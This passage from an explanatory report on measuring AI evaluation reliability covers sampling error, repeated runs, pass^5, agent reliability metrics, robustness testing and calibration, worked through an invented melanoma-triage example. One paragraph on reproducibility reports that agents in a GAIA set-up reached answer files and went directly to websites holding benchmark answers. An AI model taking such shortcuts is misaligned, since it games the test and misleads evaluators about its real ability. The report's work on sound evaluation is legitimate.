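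In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photographs per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With four photographs per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 200 photographs give about as much information as 80 independent ones.

The same applies to language models when a benchmark has several questions about one passage, or 20 rewordings of one request. Standard corrections for grouped questions exist, but *Position* found that they are also unreliable when the test is small.

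### How many trials a strict limit needs

Some acceptance criteria concern failures that should almost never happen, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. So a tester who sees no failures in about 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. More generally, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

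| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

These are one-sided limits. If the report uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the figure for 1 in 1,000 rises to nearly 3,700.

Such a test is also hard to pass for a system whose true failure rate is below the limit. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, has only about a 37% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. If a tester sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,740 trials to use the last column, the confidence is no longer 95% unless the tester planned for both stages from the start, because the extension gives an unsafe system a second chance to pass.

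The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If an agent attempts 30 tasks 100 times each, the 3,000 attempts won't reveal a failure that occurs only on a kind of task that isn't among the 30.

### A fixed benchmark or all similar questions

The choice of test items introduces sampling error only when a claim extends beyond those items. The triage model's sensitivity on the 200 melanomas in the test is exactly 90%, apart from any uncertainty in the diagnoses. The interval from 85.1% to 93.4% applies to claims about other patients.

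*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for language models. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark. Evaluators usually report a single percentage without saying which they mean.

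Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often nearly the same, but their intervals differ. The usual method averages the scores and divides their standard deviation by √n to get a standard error. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, this makes the intervals too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. The intervals are valid for generalized accuracy, though an evaluator can narrow them by running each question several times.

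Keller and colleagues also try a third approach, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

where P is the probability of a correct answer. The "mixed" part is that the abilities are fixed quantities to estimate, while the difficulties are random draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. The analyst fits the equation to all the models' answers at once, then averages P over the whole distribution of difficulties to get each model's generalized accuracy.

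Keller and colleagues applied this to 22 leading models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave accuracy estimates similar to those of the other methods but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So a leaderboard could correctly rank one model above another even though the evidence didn't show that it would do better on new questions of the same kind.

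Chemistry questions had especially high fitted difficulties for these models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the fitted difficulties. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task with word problems about small tables, they tended to get the same result on repeated runs of the same question, but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task of spotting logical fallacies, the questions were more alike in difficulty and the models were less consistent on each one.

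The narrower intervals depend on assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed, though NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them. Every estimate of generalized accuracy also has a more basic problem, which is that benchmark writers rarely draw questions at random from a defined population. The set of "all similar questions" is therefore only loosely defined, and it may not include a deployer's own tasks.

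### Running the same test again

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between answers to the same question prediction noise, and the variation due to the choice of questions data noise. The two add up. If a model tries N questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

(B + W/K) / N

where B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average of p(1 − p), p being its chance of success on a given question. Increasing K reduces only the second term. Increasing N reduces both.

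Bjarnason and colleagues measured prediction noise by running each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks. They used three models, two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters into each choice of word. This made 60,000 attempts in total. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The runs still varied at temperature 0, which should remove chance altogether. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change a word near the start, and the agent then takes a different route through the task.

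Developers often report improvements of two or three points from a single run of each agent, but noise alone can produce differences of that size. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester would need nine or ten runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points on the same benchmark. A single task can also account for much of the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks. Its lead on one of those tasks was 0.300, and nobody had repeated the run.

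Extra runs only modestly reduce the error in claims about new tasks. The model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. The ordinary standard error for a single run is √(0.314 × 0.686 / 500), or 2.1 points. Because variances add, variation between runs makes up only about a quarter of the total variance (1.0² / 2.1²). Averaging ten runs cuts the error on the fixed benchmark from 1.0 point to 0.3, but the error for new, similar tasks falls only from 2.1 points to about 1.8. Spending the same money on more tasks would reduce that second error further.

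Comparing two models on the same questions is another easy way to reduce noise, because hard questions are hard for both. Suppose one model gets 70% of 500 questions right and another gets 73%. If the tester treats the results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. But if the models disagree on only 25 questions, and the second model is right on 20 of them, the paired standard error is 1.0 point, a third of the gap.

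### Two agents with a 70% success rate

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of attempts. The first has a 70% chance on every task, so its chance of five successes in a row is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The second always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its chance of five successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 70%. A deployer can find out which tasks the second agent fails and give them to a person, but can't do this for the first agent because it can fail on any task.

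Pass^5 is the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, which makes it stricter than pass@5, the chance that at least one does. To estimate pass^5 from m runs of each task, the tester computes C(c, 5) / C(m, 5) for each task, where c is the number of successful runs and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and then averages over the tasks. The table shows two of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. The last column shows what pass^5 would be if every task were equally hard for the agent.

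| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five | All five if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (R2E-Gym scaffold) | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 (nano-agent scaffold) | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Both agents lie between the two extremes. Devstral-2 is closer to the predictable one, since in five attempts at each task, it solves about half of them every time and about a quarter of them never.

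### Twelve metrics for reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve metrics across four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is how far an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness concerns how the agent responds to changed inputs and conditions, and predictability concerns its stated confidence. Safety here covers only how often the agent breaks set rules and how bad the consequences are.

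The first version of the study covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs, and the final version, from mid-2026, covers 15. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent tried each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The researchers also tested each agent with reworded instructions, changed data formats, and tools that failed 20% of the time. Afterwards they asked it how confident it was, and another language model checked its record for broken rules.

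All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The ranges in the last column come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks.

| Metric | How to compute it | Lowest to highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | | |
| Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed | 0.55–0.87 |
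| Types of action | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between distributions) between the mixes of actions in two runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Order of actions | 1 − average edit distance between the sequences of actions in two runs, as a share of the longer one | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation / mean for cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
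| **Robustness** | | |
| Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Environment | Accuracy with changed formats / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions / normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| **Predictability** | | |
| Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, over groups of tasks with similar confidence | 0.36–0.93 |
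| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 | 0.43–0.84 |
| **Safety** | | |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Harm | 1 − average severity in tasks with a broken rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, after the two action scores are combined into one. Predictability is the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues compute safety as 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm). They leave it out of the overall score because an average would hide catastrophic behavior that occurs 1% of the time in an agent that otherwise behaves well.

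Their main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. In the tracker, one agent has an accuracy of 27.6% and an overall reliability of 0.76, while the most accurate agent has 80.0% and 0.85. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 was also more consistent on the airline tasks (0.84) than on GAIA (0.61), according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

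The comparison between progress in reliability and progress in accuracy is weaker than it looks, because two of the three robustness metrics are already close to 1 for most agents. These metrics can hardly rise, and they slow the growth of any average that includes them. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede in *New Paper*, their article about the first version, that slower progress than in accuracy isn't necessarily slow. A straight-line projection would bring agents to full reliability in three years, though the researchers expect each further tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. The results are also limited because the study used only two benchmarks, with a single scaffold for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. With only 26 airline tasks, the standard error of an agent's accuracy on similar tasks could be as much as ten percentage points, however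 many times the agent repeats the tasks.

The finding about consistency is better supported, but the metric needs careful interpretation. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that agent an outcome consistency of 0.76 and an accuracy of 20.5%. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the figures are 0.80 and 60.3%. The older model scores nearly as well on consistency because the metric counts steady failure as consistent. For a deployer who wants steady success, pass^5 is a more suitable metric.

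The formula for outcome consistency has also changed. The original compared the variance between runs with the largest variance possible at the task's success rate, but it applied a small-sample correction that always made the variance between runs too large. As a result, any task without five identical outcomes got a negative score, which the software rounded up to zero. Four readers independently reported the mistake. Under the new formula, a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36 and one with three scores 0.04. The first version's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency therefore can't be compared with the current range.

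The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and its expected score is 0.2. For the two agents with a 70% success rate, the expected scores after five runs are 0.33 and 1, so the metric distinguishes them. Princeton University explains that the score is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate the agent's underlying behaviour. That's reasonable as long as nobody compares a score from five runs with one from 20.

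### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely the results agree when the same team repeats a test on the same model with the same protocol and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when a different team runs the test with its own equipment. These words have different definitions in some fields, so evaluators should define both terms in their report.

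Repeatability and reproducibility are properties of a test, whereas consistency is a property of the system under test. An inconsistent agent can have a repeatable score. For example, if an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, nobody can predict whether it will solve a particular task, but its total score will usually be between 66% and 74%.

For repeatability, a report should record:

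- the exact version of the model, its settings (including temperature and any random seed) and the dates of the runs
- the number of runs per item, and whether every run used the same items
- the result of every run on every item, or at least the spread between runs and the variance for each task
- what the testers did with runs that crashed or timed out

For reproducibility, another team needs all of that and also:

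- the test items, or a description good enough to collect comparable ones, with the rules for leaving items out
- the full prompts, the scaffold, the tools and any internet access
- the grader, its rubric and the results of checking it against human judgements
- the formula for each metric and the method for each interval, including how the testers grouped related items
- transcripts of the agent's work, where privacy and security allow

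The transcripts matter because a score may have an unintended cause. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that without them nobody can check whether an agent followed the rules in reaching its answer. The Princeton group later found that its own GAIA set-up had given agents access to the correct answers. The answers were in a file the agents could open, some folder names revealed which benchmark it was, and some agents went directly to websites that had copies of the questions and answers. The group closed all three routes. A team that reran the tests with the old software could closely reproduce the earlier scores and still be wrong about what the agents can do.

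The company can freeze the triage model's network, rerun it on the stored photographs and expect almost identical counts. Reproducing the result is harder, since another team would need to collect its own photographs and confirm the diagnoses. It is harder still when an outside team tests a language model over the internet, because the provider can change or withdraw the model. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore treat a measured failure rate as belonging to a specific version of the whole measurement set-up, not to the model alone. They want any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow documented and the affected parts tested again.

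## Measuring robustness

Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when inputs or conditions change in specified ways. For example, if the company's test photographs were sharp and well lit, the sensitivity of 90% may not hold for the dark or blurred ones that a nurse in a busy practice will sometimes take. A buyer can learn nothing from the claim that a model is "robust" unless the changes are specified, because every model fails if the change is large enough.

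### What a robustness claim must state

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks from two international standards bodies. In its first part, ISO (2021) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, break the idea into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable, and which changes must it withstand? Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, similarly want each claim to name the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. For the triage model, a complete claim could look like this (the figures are again invented):

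| Part of the claim | Triage model |
|---|---|
| System | The model at its current cut-off |
| Change | Blur and lower brightness in photographs of lesions |
| Size of the change | Blur up to 3 pixels wide, brightness up to 40% lower |
| Behaviour to preserve | Sensitivity for melanoma |
| Tolerated loss | 10 percentage points |

If the company left out the size, it could test with blur too slight for anyone to notice. The behaviour matters just as much, because a model that flagged every dark photograph would lose no sensitivity but would fill the urgent queue with harmless moles. The practices therefore also need a second claim, about specificity.

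### The same lesions in worse photographs

The company makes a blurred, darker copy of each photograph and runs the model again. It now finds 162 of the 200 melanomas instead of 180.

| | Found in the blurred copy | Missed in the blurred copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the original | 158 | 22 | 180 |
| Missed in the original | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The model lost 22 melanomas and gained 4, so sensitivity fell by 18 / 200, or 9 points. Because both results come from the same lesions, the standard error of the difference is

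√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

where b is the number lost, c is the number gained and n is the number of melanomas. This gives √(26 − 1.62) / 200, or about 2.5 points, and a 95% interval from roughly 4 to 14 points. McNemar's test, which uses only the lesions whose result changed, asks how often a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur if the blur made no difference. The answer is about once in 2,000 tests.

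If the company had instead taken dark photographs of 200 other people with melanoma, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the interval would run from about 2 to 16. The difference might also have arisen because the second group's melanomas were harder to spot in any light, a possibility that pairing rules out.

A report that gives only the two percentages also hides how many individual results changed. Sensitivities of 90% and 81% could come from 18 losses and no gains, or from 38 losses and 20 gains. In the second case, the result for 58 of the 200 patients would depend on the quality of the photograph. The report should therefore include the table of paired results.

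### Absolute loss, relative loss and the worst case

Let S₀ be the score under the original conditions and S₁ the score after a change.

- Absolute loss = S₀ − S₁
- Relative loss = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀
- Worst-case performance = the lowest S₁ among all the changes tested

Each of these can favour a different model. The table adds invented blur results for the rival model, which found 160 melanomas in the original photographs, and for a third, weaker model. Only one change is tested, so the worst case is the score on the blurred copies.

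| | Original sensitivity | Worst case | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage model | 90% | 81% | 9 points | 10.0% |
| Rival | 80% | 73% | 7 points | 8.8% |
| Third model | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 10.0% |

The third model has the smallest absolute loss, the rival has the smallest relative loss, and the triage model finds the most melanomas in bad photographs. The practices should look first at the worst case, because it determines how many patients the software misses. The losses are more useful for deciding what to fix. A large loss suggests that better cameras or a check for blurred pictures would help, whereas the third model would do badly with any camera.

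The choice between absolute and relative loss can change a study's conclusion. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, before and after replacing words in the test with synonyms. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 points. Larger models tended to lose more points, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and the researchers concluded that larger models were less robust on this test. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, lost 9.3 points from 80.4%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.1 points from 62.8%. But relative to their starting scores, the larger model lost 11.6% and the smaller one lost 12.9%, which reverses the order. The smallest Llama model lost less than a point, but it started at 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would give, so its score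 could hardly fall further.

Worst-case performance also has a weakness, because each extra change tested can lower it but never raise it. A provider that tests 20 changes will therefore usually report a worse figure than one that tests three. A stricter version counts a case as correct only if the model gets it right under every condition. In the example, the model does this for 158 of 200 cases, or 79%, which is lower than either sensitivity.

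### New clinics, attacks and proofs

Blur is a natural corruption, a change that occurs unintentionally. Testers usually apply such changes artificially to existing test images. For example, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses medical images altered with noise, blur, contrast changes and file compression, and reports the average performance across them. This average can hide very poor performance on one type of change.

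A new hospital or population is harder to test, because the tester can't image the same patients in both places. Tamponi and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study that trained a model on images from Shenzhen, China, tested it on images from the United States, and compared AUROC on the two sets. The Chinese labels marked confirmed cases of tuberculosis, while the American labels marked features associated with it, so a fall in AUROC could come from differences in patients, equipment or labels. A report on a change of site should compare the two groups on case mix and diagnostic method before attributing a fall in performance to the model.

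In an attack, somebody deliberately alters the input to make the model fail. The claim must include a limit on the alteration, since an attacker with no limit could replace the whole photograph. The same study of biomedical images used a limit of 4/255, which normally means that no pixel value may change by more than 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The metric is the share of cases the model still gets right under attack, or its complement, the attack success rate. Tamponi and colleagues' other medical example is a kidney cancer classifier whose testers used six attacks, each at three strengths. Several attacks are necessary because surviving a weak one proves little, and even a model that survives all six may fail under a different attack.

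In formal methods, the analyst describes the network and the permitted changes mathematically, then uses a program to check whether any permitted change alters the output. According to the second part of the ISO series (ISO, 2023), the result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. Suppose that attacks within the limit make the triage model miss 30 of the 180 melanomas it had found, and the program proves that 110 of the others would still be detected under any such attack. The number that would be detected under every attack within the limit is then between 110 and 150, because the remaining 40 cases are inconclusive. Proofs become difficult as networks grow, and a proof about small changes to pixels provides no evidence about how the model would perform at a new clinic.

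### Rewording a prompt

The most common robustness test for language models is to ask the same question in different words. In early results, the wording made a large difference. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model.

Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on science questions by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether its answers were right, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. They concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation.

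Their own human graders found more mixed results. Over six sets of 50 questions, the answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the outcome. The averages stayed steady because gains and losses cancelled out, as they partly did with the lesions. That 27% matters to a deployer whose customers each ask a question once. Using a language model as the judge adds another source of variation, since the judge's score may depend on the wording of its own prompt, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out.

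Newer models are still sensitive to small changes to their input. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces, quotation marks, irrelevant context and paraphrases to standard benchmarks. They tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models. Among the open-weight models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it overstates the problem for a buyer choosing between a good model and a poor one.

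Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correct answers between the difficulty of the questions and the changes. The share attributed to the changes was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each version of a question ran only once, so this share also includes randomness, and they call it an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

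The tester must also check that a reworded question is still the same question. Romanou and colleagues checked a sample of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. Kostić and colleagues' synonyms are less convincing. In one example, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the established name of the theory, so a well-informed person might also hesitate, and some of the 7.7-point loss may reflect harder questions.

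Scores can also move without changing the ranking. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how unusual the alien creatures invented by language models are, therefore checks both whether different prompt wordings put the models in the same order and how far the scores move. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. With a fixed acceptance threshold of 6, it would fail on two of the six wordings, even if all six produced the same ranking.

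*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) is a good example of how to report such a test. The study excluded any rewording that either of two judges rejected, without regard to the tested models' answers. It matched 262 reworded prompts to their originals and gave a 95% interval for each change. It found no statistically reliable shift in four models, and limited this conclusion to the kinds of rewording it had tried.

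### When a tool fails

An agent also depends on tools that can time out, disappear or return wrong data. Testers study this by causing such failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks with four kinds of fault, for 1,920 trials in all. The agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool returned an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without any fault, so 58.8% is an overestimate of their ability to detect wrong values.

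The study also shows why a robustness test needs a repeated run without the change. Kraishan counted an agent as recovered if it ended in the same state as in its own fault-free run. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a 60% recovery rate after a fault would be almost normal. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below this baseline, to 39.9%.

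Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found a much larger drop in performance. The average task score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion. The two studies measure different outcomes on different tasks, but the types of fault probably explain much of the gap. Kraishan's faults occurred once and later calls worked normally, while many of Iannillo and Owotogbe's were permanent. An agent can retry after a timeout, but it may be unable to finish a task if the only suitable tool never comes back.

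A failed task does not by itself show that an agent ignored evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents false information, such as a message confirming a flight change that had not gone through. In 44 of the runs where an agent relied on the false information, contradicting evidence eventually appeared, but in only 17 of those did it appear before the agent first used the information. In the other 27, the agent could not have known from that evidence that the information was false when it first used it, although one could fault it for not checking.

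### One kind of robustness is weak evidence of another

The table uses the Brittlebench results to compare kinds of change. For four of the models, it shows the largest loss within each group of changes, in percentage points averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
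| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of the eight models, GPT-5 lost the least performance from stray characters and the most from paraphrases. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite pattern. A provider could make either model look robust by choosing to test only one type of change.

Image models show similar differences. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes a known trade-off in which training a model to resist attacks makes it less accurate on data from a different source, but finds that such training sometimes improves accuracy on that data. Two changes to the images can also reduce accuracy equally but carry different risks. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared corrupted images with images of subtypes absent from training, such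 as an unfamiliar breed within a known class. At equal losses of accuracy, the model's confidence fell by 17.3 points for the corrupted images and by 9.9 for the new subtypes. A system that passes uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch fewer of the errors on new subtypes.

The best opposing evidence comes from *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The study evaluated more than 100,000 image models and found that a model that copes better with one shift in the data tends to cope better with others. This is useful to a developer choosing a training method, but it is a tendency across many models and the exceptions above are large, so a buyer still needs a test of each change that matters. Jeon and colleagues also found that two shifts together usually do more harm than one. Romanou and colleagues saw the same with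 prompts, where some pairs of changes cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%.

### How the range of changes decides the score

Suppose the company makes five versions of its photographs, from slightly to severely blurred and dark, and the test described earlier used the fourth. The model finds 179, 178, 174, 162 and 130 of the 200 melanomas in the five versions. The average loss is 1.5 points if the company tests only the first three versions and 7.7 points if it tests all five. The loss on the fifth version alone is 25 points. All three figures are correct, but a company that wants to sell the model has a reason to report the 1.5-point loss.

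The best protection is to take the range from field data. The company could collect a few thousand photographs from ordinary practices, including those that nurses threw away, and measure their sharpness and brightness. It could then test at levels that cover, say, 99% of them, and report the loss at each level and how common that level is. For agents, the equivalent is to test on live services. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that runs tasks on production servers with real usage limits and mismatched data formats.

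Field data has gaps, especially for a new product or a rare event. Experts can fill them by starting from the intended use. A dermatologist and a practice nurse could list what goes wrong with photographs, such as hair over the lesion, glare, or a camera held too far away. Tamponi and colleagues suggest considering the use case, the data and the type of model in turn, because each has its own likely changes. Expert lists depend on the people who write them, so the report should name their roles, give the reason for each limit and record what they left out. The company should fix the range before it sees any results, as it does with the acceptance threshold and for the same reason.

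### Auditing the claim, and what ISO/IEC 24029 supplies

An auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim as written. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and drew up 43 requirements for such audits, then added one on outside components and suppliers after surveying 128 practitioners. The requirements include stating and justifying exclusions, checking whether robustness comes at the expense of other properties such as fairness, and reassessing the system when the data or conditions change. Respondents agreed with the statements in 81.2% of their ratings, but this is mild support because few people would object to most of the statements. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list reach better conclusions.

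The 2021 overview in ISO/IEC 24029 sets out six steps, from stating robustness goals to deciding whether the system has met them, and sorts methods into statistical, formal and empirical. The 2023 part covers formal methods and explains how to bound a system's "domain", the set of inputs it should handle. In one example, for face detection, the face must be at least 40 by 40 pixels, and detection typically needs more than 70% of it to be visible.

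A third part, on statistical methods, is the most relevant to an evaluation report. It is still a draft, although ISO lists voting on it as closed. The December 2025 text (ISO, 2025) asks testers to specify the changes and their intensity, starting from either the intended use or observed failures. They must test changes separately where possible and also in meaningful combinations. The draft recommends "minimal pairs", which are inputs that differ only in the change under test, such as the original and blurred photographs. Testers must also set a threshold in advance and justify it.

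The published parts and the draft give no general figure for an acceptable loss and no list of changes for a given use, so a provider can't cite the series as the source of its numbers. Tamponi and colleagues object that standards written for every kind of use leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. They propose more specific standards for each field, with a shared collection of methods that providers can add to. They also note that the series covers only neural networks.

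The draft's decision rule also requires no allowance for sampling error, which is a more practical fault. It counts a system as robust if the measured drop is below the threshold. Under a limit of 10 points, the triage model would pass with its measured drop of 9, even though the interval extends to about 14. If the company had tested only 50 melanomas and found the same proportions, the interval would run from about zero to 19 points, and the model would still pass.

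## Measuring calibration and uncertainty

So far, the software has used the triage model's score only to decide which lesions to flag. Suppose it also shows the score to the doctor as a probability, such as "50% chance of melanoma". The doctor can rely on that number only if the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about half of the lesions it scores at 50% are melanomas.

Calibration is different from discrimination, which is the ability to tell melanomas from benign lesions. AUROC measures only discrimination. In the test set, 2% of the lesions are melanomas, so software that gave every lesion a 2% chance of being melanoma would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but it couldn't tell any two lesions apart. If the company divided all the triage model's probabilities by 100, AUROC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be far too low.

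*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the traditional risk threshold of 20% it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2-2011. A buyer who compared only AUROC would have picked the model that selects almost twice as many men.

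### Three risk groups

The company sorts its 10,000 test lesions into three groups by predicted probability (these figures are invented too).

| Average prediction | Lesions | Melanomas expected | Actual melanomas | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 8,000 | 32 | 16 | 0.2% |
| 4% | 1,600 | 64 | 64 | 4% |
| 50% | 400 | 200 | 120 | 30% |

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, shows the observed rate against the average prediction for each group. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here two points are on or near the diagonal and the third is far below. The basic diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, so a report should add the counts and an interval for each observed rate. For the third group the interval is 26% to 35%, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

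Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group, or "bin":

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |observed rate − average prediction|

The triage model's expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.0096. This is close to 0, the perfect score, even though the software shows 400 patients a 50% chance of melanoma when the true figure is about 30%. Their group gets only 4% of the weight because it has 4% of the lesions, although it has 60% of the melanomas. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.20, but in a small bin that gap may be mostly chance.

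### Brier score, intercept and slope

The values below use each group's average prediction for every lesion in that group. Log-odds means log(p / (1 − p)). The analyst fits the last two formulas by logistic regression.

| Metric | Formula | Ideal | Triage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.0177 |
| Calibration intercept | *a* in: log-odds of melanoma = *a* + log-odds of prediction | 0 | −0.57 |
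| Calibration slope | *b* in: log-odds of melanoma = *c* + *b* × log-odds of prediction | 1 | 0.89 |

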